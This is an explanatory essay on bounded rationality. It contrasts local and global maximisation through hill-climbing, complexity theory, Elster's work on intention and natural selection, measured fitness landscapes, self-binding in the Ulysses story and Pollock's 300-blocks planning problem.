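# Local and global maximisation in bounded agents, and how satisficing relates to maximising utility

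## Local and global maxima, and what makes an agent bounded

An agent, which may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine, maximises globally when it picks the best of all the actions available to it, and locally when it only takes the best step within reach. The standard theory of rational choice describes a global maximiser. Real agents have limited time, memory, computing power and information. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about what it means for such agents to choose rationally. Their arguments use a few concepts from optimisation, decision theory and computer science.

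### A row of eight options

Suppose an agent must settle on one of eight options that stand in a row.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

An option is anything the agent could choose, and its neighbours are the options one small step away. A local maximum is an option better than all its neighbours. A global maximum is an option at least as good as every other option. Suppose the options are arranged in a row, with values 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 7, and each option's neighbours are the ones next to it. The 5 and the 9 are local maxima, and the 9 is also the global maximum.

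Hill-climbing means moving to a better neighbouring option until no neighbour is better. A climber that starts at the left end goes from 1 to 3 to 5 and stops there, because the 3 and the 4 on either side are worse. To reach the 9, it would have to go down to 4 and then to 2, which the rule doesn't allow. The outcome depends on the starting point. A climber that always moves to the better of its two neighbours ends at the 5 if it starts at any of the first four positions, and at the 9 if it starts at any of the last four.

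The outcome also depends on what counts as a small step. If the climber could jump three places, the 5 would no longer be a local maximum, because the climber could reach the 6 and then climb to the 9. Jumps of two places would still leave it stuck at the 5. Longer jumps give the climber more options to examine before each move, and a climber that examines the whole row is comparing every number in it.

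An option can have more than two neighbours. In the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities, each option is a complete tour, and its neighbours might be all the tours made by swapping two cities in the order. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours, but only 190 swaps to try at each step. A hill-climber that starts from a poor tour will usually find a much shorter one, but it may well stop before it finds the shortest.

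### From single steps to whole courses of action

The same contrast applies to choices spread over time. A local maximiser takes the step with the best immediate result at each point, while a global maximiser compares whole courses of action and chooses the best. If one opening move yields 5 and allows only a follow-up worth 1, and another yields 2 and allows a follow-up worth 9, the local maximiser takes the 5 and finishes with 6. The global maximiser takes the 2 and finishes with 11, but to do so it must predict at the first move what the second will offer.

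Predictions are rarely certain, so decision theorists rank acts by expected utility: the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an act can lead to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and u(x) is the value of an outcome to the agent, then

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with two gambles, each of which either loses €10 or wins €20. In one gamble both outcomes have probability ½, while in the other the loss has probability ⅔ and the win ⅓. If the agent values euros at their face amount, the even gamble has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, and the other has ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. A maximiser takes the even gamble, and that choice is right even if the maximiser then loses €10.

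John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its modern foundation in 1944. They proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, then utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that ranking the gambles by expected utility matches the agent's own ranking. One condition is that an agent who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R. The theorem describes the pattern of the agent's preferences but gives no method for finding the top-ranked option. Finding it can be very hard when the options are whole courses of action.

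*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) surveys methods that machines use to look for courses of action with high expected utility. Its running example is an office robot that fetches mail, brings coffee and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe the robot's situation: its location (five places), the laboratory's tidiness (five degrees), and four yes-or-no features, such as whether there is mail to collect. Even this small world has 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 possible states. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number, so twenty more would bring it to about 420 million.

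Courses of action multiply in the same way. An agent with 10 choices at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ courses to compare. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in a little over three years, but three more steps would bring the time back to 3,200 years. If the robot's moves sometimes fail, as Boutilier and colleagues suppose, a single course of 20 moves can also unfold in 2²⁰ ways, so an agent that calculated expected utility by listing them would have to add up about a million terms for each course.

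### What "intractable" means

The difficulty of a problem with a huge number of options depends on whether there is a shortcut that rules out many of them at once. Twenty names can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, yet a clerk can alphabetise them by comparing two names at a time, with at most 190 comparisons, because each comparison rules out a vast number of orders.

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, usually written n. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, contrasts reasonable growth, such as n², with unreasonable growth, such as 2ⁿ. For a problem of size 100, n² is 10,000 steps and 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. A problem is intractable if the time or memory it needs grows too fast with its size for any real machine. Theorists usually count a problem as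 tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Polynomial time | The number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ (up to a constant factor) |
| NP-hard | At least as hard as every problem whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | The problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
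| EXPTIME | The problems a machine can solve in exponential time, that is, within about 2ⁿ steps or 2 raised to some fixed power of n |

The line between polynomial and exponential time only roughly separates practical methods from impractical ones. Aaronson admits that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any problem of practical size. He defends the convention because polynomial-time methods have mostly turned out to be usable, while exponential-time methods mostly have not.

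A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to fill in but only seconds to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by a theorist of the field, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group in an instant by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups.

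The P versus NP question is whether any such method exists, and it was still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe none does. The claim that an NP-hard problem is intractable therefore rests on a conjecture, though a very well supported one. The same is true of the hardest problems in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP. But theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve the hardest problems in EXPTIME.

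Two limits on these results matter for any argument about rational agents. First, the results describe the worst cases in a family of problems, and a particular case may be easy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this with jigsaw puzzles. An obvious pattern on the pieces makes the solution easy to find, while a missing or misleading pattern may force a painstaking search. Second, a proof that the exact best solution is hard to find doesn't show that a nearly best one is hard to find. An agent may be able to find a reasonably short tour through a thousand cities even when it can't find the shortest.

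### Bounded agents

A bounded agent has limited time, memory, computing power and information. Its opposite is the "economic man" of the textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as knowing every option, foreseeing the consequences of each, and being able to solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one. In 1955, the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing economic man with a model of choice that real organisms could carry out with the information and computing capacity they have. He called the subject bounded rationality. *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) defines it as the rationality of "decision makers of limited abilities".

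An agent can have all the information it needs and still be limited by its ability to use it. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the case of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, so the bettor has nothing further to observe. To comply fully with decision theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Similarly, chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, but they still cannot work out the best move in most positions.

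Philosophers disagree about whether such limits bear on what an agent ought to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* divides theories of rationality into those that treat the limits as irrelevant to the standard and those that try to accommodate them. If "ought" implies "can" for rational choice, then nobody ought to pick the best of 10²⁰ courses by a method that would take 3,200 years. A defender of the ideal can reply that a standard may be correct even though no one meets it, much as a proof can contain a mistake that no reader can find. Doyle doubts that anyone will find a single right theory of bounded rationality, partly because there are so many ways to weaken the ideal.

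### Risk and uncertainty

Agents also differ in how much they know about what might happen. In *Satisficing*, a review of research on choosing what is good enough, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) distinguish four situations. Under certainty, each option has one possible result and the agent knows it. Under risk, an option can have several results, and the agent knows all of them and their probabilities, as when betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls. Under ambiguity, the agent can still list every outcome but does not know the probabilities, as when the urn holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion unknown to the agent.

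Artinger and colleagues use "uncertainty" for situations in which the agent cannot list all the possible outcomes. Their example, taken from Savage, is planning a picnic, where things may happen that nobody could have thought of beforehand. Many economists use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, but the difference matters for expected utility. An agent facing ambiguity can replace the missing probabilities with its own best guesses and calculate expected utility, whereas under uncertainty that calculation would leave out some of the possible outcomes.

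Intractability is a separate problem from all of these, and it can arise even without uncertainty. Chess involves no dice or hidden cards, yet Artinger and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹²⁰ possible games, more than the number of atoms in the universe. They note that Savage himself placed both intractable problems and picnics outside the proper domain of expected utility theory. An agent can therefore fall short of global maximisation either because it cannot list what could happen or because it has the full list but cannot search it.

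The main views differ over what such an agent should do. The social theorist Jon Elster identifies rationality with the capacity for global maximisation, and critics answer that no finite machine can achieve this by prediction in a rich domain. The philosopher John Pollock argued that there is no best plan to find, and that agents should improve their plans piece by piece. Simon thought that choosers look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Other theorists count the resources used in search and thought, and conclude that the satisficer was maximising all along. These views disagree about whether satisficing is a form of maximising or a rival to it, and about whether a local maximum is only a trap, as the 5 was for the climber, or can also be used in a higher-level search.

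## Elster's view that rationality is the capacity for global maximisation

In the first chapter of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979, revised 1984), "Perfect rationality: beyond gradient-climbing" (another name for hill-climbing), Elster argues that human beings can maximise globally and that natural selection cannot. He wrote the chapter to argue that biologists shouldn't appeal to intentions and social scientists shouldn't appeal to biological functions, and he gives most of the space to the biologists. Evolution and human choice both produce things that look well designed, but he thought they do so in different ways, which he illustrates with two imaginary machines.

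### The locally maximising machine

The first machine is a population of organisms. Its inputs are mutations, which are small random changes in the genetic text. "Random" means that an organism's needs have no effect on which mutations occur. Elster compares mutations to misprints. Breaking a typesetter's glasses will put more misprints into the second edition of a book, but it won't favour misprints that correct errors in the first edition.

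In Elster's phrase, the machine says Yes or No to each mutation. It says Yes if the first organism with the mutation leaves more descendants than the others, so that the mutation spreads through the whole population, and No if the mutation dies out. Each accepted mutation changes the organism, and a mutation that would have helped the old organism may harm the new one, so the criteria for acceptance change each time. If the machine comes to reject every possible mutation, it has reached a local maximum and stops. A population may have several local maxima within reach, and the order in which mutations happen to occur determines which one it climbs towards.

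Natural selection is a cruder kind of hill-climbing than the one in the row of eight options, because it takes the first improvement that turns up without comparing neighbours. Elster's sketch leaves out sexual reproduction, genetic drift and much else. He defends these simplifications by saying that his conclusions concern only first principles.

### Waiting and indirect strategies

Elster defines the limits of this machine by its inability to wait or to use indirect strategies. Waiting means refusing a favourable option now to take a better one later. An indirect strategy means accepting an unfavourable option now to reach a better one later. He illustrates both with a protein that has three possible forms. The population starts with form A, and form C is the best.

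| | Order of fitness | Possible single mutations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching C may require waiting | C best, then B, then A | A to B, A to C | If B occurs first, the population takes it and can't get to C |
| Reaching C requires an indirect strategy | C best, then A, then B | A to B, B to C | The population rejects B, so it never gets to C |

Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, compares the second case to a word game in which the player changes one letter at a time and each resulting sentence must make sense. In his example, the player can't get from "I tend my looks" to "I send my books" by way of "I send my looks", because that sentence is nonsense. Similarly, in evolution, an organism with a nonsensical protein leaves no descendants to take the next step.

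People use both waiting and indirect strategies all the time. Elster's simplest example of an indirect strategy is investment, in which the investor consumes less now to consume more later. He borrows a motto for it from the philosopher Leibniz, *reculer pour mieux sauter* (stepping back to jump further). The climber stuck on the 5 would need to do this to reach the 9. His economic example of waiting is the patent system. Patents stop firms from copying an invention at once, which slows the spread of new technology, but they also encourage invention, so there is more technology to spread. In politics, a movement may hold back from acting at the first opportunity (anti-activism, an example of waiting) or accept a worse situation for a while (anti-reformism, an indirect strategy) if it expects to achieve more in the end.

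The 2007 book gives more domestic examples. Someone with a good young wine can leave it in the cellar to improve, and someone with an acceptable offer of marriage can hold out for a better match. Elster points out that waiting can fail, since a better match may never come along. Stepping back to a worse state also makes sense only if the agent can survive it and the eventual gain outweighs the temporary loss.

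### Where the burden of proof lies

Elster's claim is about what a scientist may assume before looking at a particular case. A biologist may assume that any small change to a feature of an organism would reduce its reproductive success, because selection is a general mechanism for climbing to local maxima. The biologist has no grounds to assume the same of every large change, so if a feature is a global maximum, that needs a special explanation. Elster thinks people do have a general mechanism for reaching global maxima, so in human choice the failures need a special explanation.

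Elster attributes the capacity for global maximisation to intention, which he described in 2007 as "the ability to re-present the absent". A person can think about an option that is out of sight and choose the next step accordingly. Natural selection cannot do this, because a mutation that would be useful in a thousand generations has no effect on which organisms breed today.

The capacity for global maximisation must itself have evolved, and Elster accepts that hill-climbing by natural selection ultimately explains it. But he insists that selection explains only why human beings have a general capacity for solving problems, and that this capacity then explains what they do in particular cases. If someone saves for a pension, a biologist shouldn't look for the reproductive advantage of pensions. Elster was opposing writers who gave direct biological explanations of specific patterns of behaviour.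 His account also implies that natural selection, which can only maximise locally, can produce creatures capable of maximising globally.

However, Elster's examples of human choice show only that people can look past the nearest local maximum, not that they can maximise globally. To invest or to wait, an agent needs to think of one better option beyond the next step, whereas to maximise globally it has to find an option at least as good as every other. Someone who saves money has escaped one local maximum, but saving may not have been the best use of the money. The next view to consider is that no finite machine can survey all the options by prediction.

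### Whether natural selection gets stuck

Elster's account of selection assumes that mutations are small, but he knew of exceptions. In gene duplication, an organism acquires a second copy of a gene. The spare copy can mutate into something useless and later into something better than the original, taking one step backwards and then two steps forwards. Elster replied that the importance of such events was unclear, and that no duplication makes a jump as large as the one from the horse-drawn carriage to the car. He also allowed for preadaptation, in which a feature that evolved for one use suits another when the environment changes. For example, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. Preadaptation can bring a population to a global maximum it couldn't otherwise have reached, but only by luck.

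In 2007 Elster added that an inferior form may survive long enough to give rise to a better one, but he still held that natural selection tends to end in a "local maximum trap".

Biologists can now test this. They picture the possible versions of a gene as places in a landscape, where the height of each place is the fitness of an organism with that version. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the picture in 1932 and worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks. Nearly all work on the question was theoretical for almost eighty years.

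Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured one such landscape in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). They studied the *E. coli* gene for DHFR, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They edited nine letters of the gene's DNA, each of which can take four values, giving 4⁹ = 262,144 variants. They grew bacteria with all these variants together in the antibiotic and counted each variant before and after. The variants that became more common were fitter. This gave them fitness values for 99.7 per cent of the variants.

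Two variants are neighbours if they differ by one letter, so each has up to 27 neighbours. The team analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 variants and found 514 peaks, or local maxima. At 408 of these peaks, the bacteria did worse than bacteria with the ordinary gene. Only 74 peaks, about one in seven, counted as high.

Papkou and colleagues simulated a million climbs from random starting points, and 76.5 per cent ended on a high peak. If a climber were equally likely to end on any peak, about 14 per cent would. They also ran a more realistic simulation of 2,600 whole populations, in which different mutants competed with each other, and 73.1 per cent of the populations reached a high peak.

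The climbs did so well because the high peaks could be reached from far more of the landscape than the low ones. A typical low peak could be reached by uphill steps from only 28 variants, while a typical high peak could be reached from 69 per cent of the landscape. Having many neighbours also helps, as Elster's word game illustrates. He got stuck because he changed "tend" to "send" first. The same two changes work in the other order, because changing "looks" to "books" first gives "I tend my books", which a librarian might well say. Five changes can be made in up to 120 orders. Papkou and colleagues found that, for variants five changes away from a high peak within their reach, 21 per cent of the shortest routes ran uphill all the way, which can give a population about 25 routes to the peak.

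Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, checked whether this result was typical. When they repeated the simulation with a rule that accepted only improvements, 76.4 per cent of the climbs reached a high peak. With all the measured variants included, the landscape had 4,055 peaks, and 69.1 per cent of climbs reached the top 14 per cent of them. They then ran the same test on five other measured landscapes, including those for a yeast gene and the coronavirus spike protein. Across all six landscapes, between 32.4 and 96.9 per cent of climbs reached the top 14 per cent of peaks. The lowest figure was for a fluorescent protein, with height measured by brightness.

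The main reason for the variation is ruggedness, which depends on how many peaks a landscape has for its size. On artificial landscapes with completely random heights, only about a quarter of climbs reached the top 14 per cent of peaks. Papkou and colleagues had thought that their *E. coli* landscape had about as many peaks as a random one, but Li and Zhang found that it had between 9 and 35 per cent as many, depending on the method of comparison. This relative smoothness partly explains why the landscape was easy to climb.

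These findings are consistent with Elster's description of the mechanism, since the climbers neither waited nor stepped down. They also support his refusal to presume a global maximum. A high peak need not be the highest, and when Papkou and colleagues started a thousand climbs from the same variant, they typically ended on about 30 different high peaks. But the word "trap" is misleading for most of these landscapes, because hill-climbers usually didn't end up somewhere poor. How much an agent loses by climbing depends on the landscape and has to be measured.

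The measured landscapes are also tiny. Papkou and colleagues varied three amino acids in one protein, and none of the six landscapes has more than fifteen variable sites. Real genomes can vary at far more sites. Li and Zhang note that extra dimensions often open routes to peaks that were previously out of reach, although a population may take a very long time to find them.

### A global maximum of what?

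Natural selection and human choice may not maximise the same sort of thing. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, considers Elster's contrast important but unfinished. He writes that opposing global to local optimisation in the abstract "has no clear meaning", because Elster never says what each machine maximises. Natural selection is usually taken to maximise reproductive success, but there is no natural equivalent for people, because a person can maximise at several levels. The same diner might want the best meal tonight, the best use of a month's food budget, or the best rule for choosing meals without thinking about them.

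Even for natural selection, it is disputed whether the process tends to maximise anything, a question that Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, describes as having long occupied theorists. Social behaviour is an especially hard case, because its evolution can lead to states that look worse than the alternatives. Elster gives an example. Suppose that fish swim in loose schools, and a mutation makes one fish move to the middle, where predators are less likely to catch it. The mutation spreads, and the school becomes more compact, which makes it an easier target. Each step gives a fish an advantage over its rivals, yet all the fish end up worse off than at the start. Selection has therefore produced an improvement at every step if the measure is success relative to other fish, but a decline if it is the number of surviving offspring.

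For people, Mongin's question affects what counts as a failure. Economists often suppose that an agent multiplies the value of a future benefit by a discount factor k, between 0 and 1, for each year of delay. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and returns 3 in two years, so that the return is worth 3k² to the agent today. An agent with k = 0.9 values the return at 2.43 and should invest, while an agent with k = 0.5 values it at 0.75 and should refuse. The second agent behaves like a local maximiser that can't see past the immediate cost, but it has compared both courses and picked the better one by its own standard. Elster doesn't regard heavy discounting as irrational in itself, even when it makes a person's life short and miserable. An observer therefore can't tell from the refusal alone whether there is a failure to explain.

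### Elster's three conditions

Mongin noticed that Elster's next book on rationality, *Sour Grapes* (1983), seemed to neglect the contrast between local and global maximisation. The book distinguishes a thin theory of rationality from a broad one. The thin theory requires only that an agent's beliefs and desires be consistent and that its actions fit them. The broad theory also requires the beliefs and desires themselves to be rational. A review in the London Review of Books quotes Elster's proposal to assess this by looking at how the beliefs and desires were formed.

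Elster, in *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, gives a test for individual acts, and he repeats it in substance in 2007. An act is rational if it meets three conditions:

1. The act is the best way to satisfy the agent's desires, given the agent's beliefs.
2. The beliefs are the ones that the agent's evidence best supports.
3. The agent has gathered the best amount of evidence, given its desires and the cost of finding out more.

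The agent must also act for these reasons and not get the right result by luck. Elster illustrates this with smokers. Like non-smokers, they tend to overestimate the dangers of smoking, but they also have a self-serving bias towards underestimating them. If the two errors cancelled out exactly, a smoker's belief would be accurate but not rational.

*Ulysses and the Sirens* defines rationality by what a kind of agent is able to do, while this test's three conditions judge a single act from the agent's own point of view. An act can pass the test and still leave the agent on a local maximum. Suppose the climber on the 5 has good evidence that the row contains nothing better and that looking further would probably not be worthwhile. Staying put then meets all three conditions, even though the row contains a 9. Elster keeps the idea of the best but now applies it to the agent's reasoning instead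 of the result. The third condition also makes room for bounded agents, because it takes the cost of information into account.

Elster admits that each condition can fail to give an answer. An agent may be unable to rank two options, for instance because it can't tell which of two children would enjoy an ice cream more. The evidence may not support any definite belief about the distant future, or about what other people will do when they are trying to guess the agent's choice. The third condition is the most troublesome, because the agent needs more evidence to know how much evidence is worth gathering, which starts a regress. He concludes that people must often act "without any illusion that the decision is in any sense optimal".

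Mongin goes further and separates rationality from optimisation altogether. Suppose that someone prefers x to y and y to z, but is indifferent between x and z. These preferences are inconsistent by the usual standard, yet x is still a best choice from the three, because the person prefers neither of the others to it. Conversely, an agent who always prefers more money and may name any sum has consistent preferences but no best choice. If rationality means consistency, then choosing the best is an additional rule, and other rules could replace it. Mongin names Simon's satisficing as one alternative. He finds *Ulysses and the Sirens* muddled on this point, because it draws on Simon several times but also equates rational action with optimisation. *Sour Grapes* is more careful, allowing a weaker sense in which an act is rational if it is one way of getting what the agent wants, whether or not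 it is the best way.

Elster later moved away from the weaker sense. In his 2007 book, he calls his three conditions "optimality requirements", and he opens the chapter on foresight with a section called "Beyond Gradient Climbing", which returns to waiting and stepping back. He seems never to have given up his 1979 thesis, and he never supplied the missing account of what people maximise.

### A capacity that people often fail to use

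Elster points out that people who can plan far ahead may still not do so. He thinks most people often change their minds when a temptation or an unpleasant task comes close. His example is a patient who books a dental appointment a month ahead and cancels it two days before, with a false story about a funeral. In the same book, he says rational-choice theory explains less than he used to believe.

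If people often fail to do what is best over the long run, this weakens Elster's claim about the burden of proof more than his claim that human beings have the capacity for global maximisation. A capacity can be real even if people seldom use it, and a few clear cases of investment are enough to show that people can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. But a social scientist who assumes that people do maximise globally would often be wrong.

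Elster could reply that the assumption is useful because it makes the failures visible. Mongin doubts that this works in practice, because models of rational choice are so flexible that the first one a researcher tries usually fits, leaving no failure to learn from. For example, if the discount factor k is set low enough, the model will fit almost any short-sighted act.

Elster's best answer to weakness of will is to bind oneself in advance, as Ulysses does in the story that gives Elster's book its title. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and he knows he won't be able to resist it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Elster calls this "imperfect rationality", in which a person can't count on behaving rationally later and arranges things now so that this won't matter. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* gives Elster's definition, by which an agent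 binds itself if it acts now to remove some of the options it would otherwise have later, and removing them now is easier than resisting them then.

Self-binding is an indirect strategy in which the agent gives up freedom, and sometimes money, for a better result later. Some people save in Christmas accounts that pay no interest and allow no withdrawals before Christmas. A local maximiser would never open one, since an ordinary account is better at every step. So the capacity to look ahead can govern a person's conduct even if they use it only once, before the temptation arrives.

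Verbeek objects that Elster underestimates what a decision alone can do. In his example, Ulysses is walking home from the office and will soon pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He decides to wave and walk on. On Elster's account, the decision is useless by itself, and Ulysses needs to take another road. Verbeek thinks the decision can be a reason to keep walking. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that people make plans because they have little time and information when the moment to act arrives. A plan settles the question in advance, and a rational planner doesn't reopen it without new information. If Verbeek is right, a bounded agent can stick to a long-run course without first putting temptation out of reach.

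Both accounts assume that the earlier Ulysses is the one to obey. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates should know which Ulysses to trust. This raises Mongin's objection again. Suppose that in the afternoon Ulysses values an evening at home at 10 and an evening at the bar at 6, and that the values swap when he hears his friends. Neither evening is the global maximum until he decides which set of values counts, and being able to compare every option doesn't settle that.

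Verbeek's answer depends on why the values change. Ulysses has reason to distrust a judgement he makes at the door of a noisy bar, so he should decide beforehand. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls disgusting, and has noticed that older boys don't, can also predict that his preferences will change. But he has no reason to think his judgement at sixteen will be worse, so he shouldn't bind himself to avoid girls.

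## The argument that finite machines cannot optimise globally by prediction

Elster credits people with the capacity for global maximisation. The obvious way to exercise it is predictive global optimisation, which means forecasting where each possible course of action leads and choosing the one with the highest expected utility. The argument that no finite machine can do this in a rich domain, where many features of the world matter and choices have long consequences, starts from three premises:

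1. Which course of action is best depends on all the later situations that the available courses could lead to.
2. The number of these situations grows exponentially with the number of steps and the number of features that matter.
3. Predicting these situations takes time and memory, and the predictions contain errors.

The conclusion is that no finite machine can find the best course in such a domain by prediction. If the argument is sound, this applies to people too, since brains are finite.

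### Why the best step depends on later situations

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock supports the first premise with the example of a robot that has a package to deliver and a battery to recharge. The battery is fairly low, so the robot would do better to recharge first. But if it decides to use a cheap charging station on the far side of town, where it has other errands that afternoon, it would do better to deliver the package first or to pay more at a nearer station. The best order and the best station depend on each other, so the robot has to compare combinations of actions.

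Those combinations can interact with the robot's plans for tomorrow, and so on, until the comparison covers everything the robot will ever do. The robot would then be comparing universal plans, each of which specifies what to do in every situation it could ever meet. Pollock notes that Savage considered the idea that rational agents choose between such plans, but rejected it because the world is too complex.

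The first premise is too strong as stated. A chess player who sees a forced checkmate needn't work out where the other moves lead, because nothing is better than winning. An agent that discounts the future can also ignore most of it and lose little value. If a course of action brings the same benefit every year and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the fiftieth year contributes about 0.5 per cent of the total value. Later situations matter only if they could change which course is best, and an agent can sometimes rule that out without predicting them.

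### Counting the situations

To support the second premise, Pollock imagines an agent that considers only 300 yes-or-no properties of the world. It can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, and a universal plan must give the best action for each. Pollock cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe, so the plan would need a trillion entries for every particle. He thinks people consider far more than 300 properties.

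However, a plan doesn't need a separate entry for each situation. If a planetary rover should always recharge when its battery is low, that one rule settles what to do in half of its 2³⁰⁰ situations. A thermostat has a universal plan with only two rules. Pollock accepts that a simple mail robot might have one too, and that general rules can shorten a plan. But he calls it "preposterous" to suppose they could shorten it enough for a sophisticated agent in the real world. He doesn't prove this, and his best example shows why a large number of situations is not enough to prove it.

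### The problem of the 300 blocks

A table holds 300 numbered blocks, and a panel has a button for each one. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to lift the matching block off the table. The agent earns $100 for every block the arm removes. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always lifts a dry block, but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The agent has 300 turns, and on each turn it can push one button or do nothing. Between turns it can pay $1 to look at the table and see which blocks are left, but not which are greasy.

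The first push on any block succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55, so it earns an average of

0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53.

If the block is still there after one push, it must be greasy. A second push then earns an average of

0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8.

The best plan is to push each button once and never look, which earns an average of 300 × $53 = $15,900. No plan can do better, because the agent has only 300 pushes, no push earns more than $53 on average, and looking costs money without raising that maximum.

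Pollock reports that everyone he gave the problem to quickly found the best plan. None of the decision-theoretic planning programs he surveyed at the time could solve it, and most couldn't represent it. Many of these programs work from a map of all the possible states of the world. Each of the 300 blocks is either on or off the table and either greasy or dry, which makes 4³⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸⁰. (Pollock says this exceeds his figure for particles by 52 orders of magnitude, but the difference is 102.) Since the agent can't see which blocks are greasy, the program must also track how likely each block is to be greasy or gone. That gives more than 301³⁰⁰ possible states of belief, or about 10⁷⁴⁴.

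In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock argues that the standard shortcuts do not solve the problem. A program could group situations that call for the same action, but this still leaves one group for every possible set of buttons, or 2³⁰⁰ groups. It could also solve the problem for each block separately and combine the answers. But an agent with one block and 300 turns should push, look, and push again if the block is still there, which is a bad plan when there are 299 other blocks to deal with. And because the order of pushes makes no difference, about 10⁶¹⁴ sequences are equally good, far too many to compare. Pollock suggests that people avoid these difficulties by working out what to do with one unspecified block and applying the answer to every block.

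He concludes that real agents should make plans of limited scope and not try to cover every situation. But the block problem also reveals a gap in the argument about finite machines. It has an astronomical number of situations and uncertain outcomes, yet people find the global maximum, and a few lines of arithmetic prove that they have found it. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise:

4. No shortcut lets the machine rule out most courses of action without examining them.

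### What theorists have proved about shortcuts

Complexity theorists have tested this premise for several kinds of planning. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any method that can always tell whether a player can force a win in chess on an n × n board needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. They assumed that larger boards have more pieces and that no rule ends the game after a certain number of moves without a capture or pawn move. With a suitable rule of that kind, the problem is in PSPACE and may be easier.

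The theorem doesn't cover ordinary chess, because the board has a fixed size. A finite table could in principle list a perfect move for every position, but it would be impractically large because there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions. This is still far fewer than the 10¹²⁰ possible games, because many games pass through the same position.

In classical planning, the agent knows the starting situation, its actions never fail, and a list of yes-or-no features describes the world. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that just deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. One source of difficulty is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 64 discs from one peg to another takes at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

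In real life, actions can fail and agents can't see everything. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 how limited observation affects the difficulty of planning. If the agent always knows what situation it is in, a machine can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of situations. That is practical for the office robot with its 400 situations, but not for an agent with 2³⁰⁰. If the agent has only partial information about its situation, finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, even when the situations are few enough to list and the number of steps is fixed in advance. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

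Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan would reach the goal with more than a given probability. More time and memory wouldn't help, because the problem is undecidable. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that will stop after a known number of steps.

### How hard prediction is

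The third premise has two parts, the computation that prediction requires and the errors it makes. On the first part, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard to calculate the probability of an event from a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which events influence which others, and how strongly. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that it is also NP-hard to guarantee an estimate of the event's probability, given some evidence, within any fixed margin smaller than ½. Always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½, and unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee a smaller fixed margin in every case.

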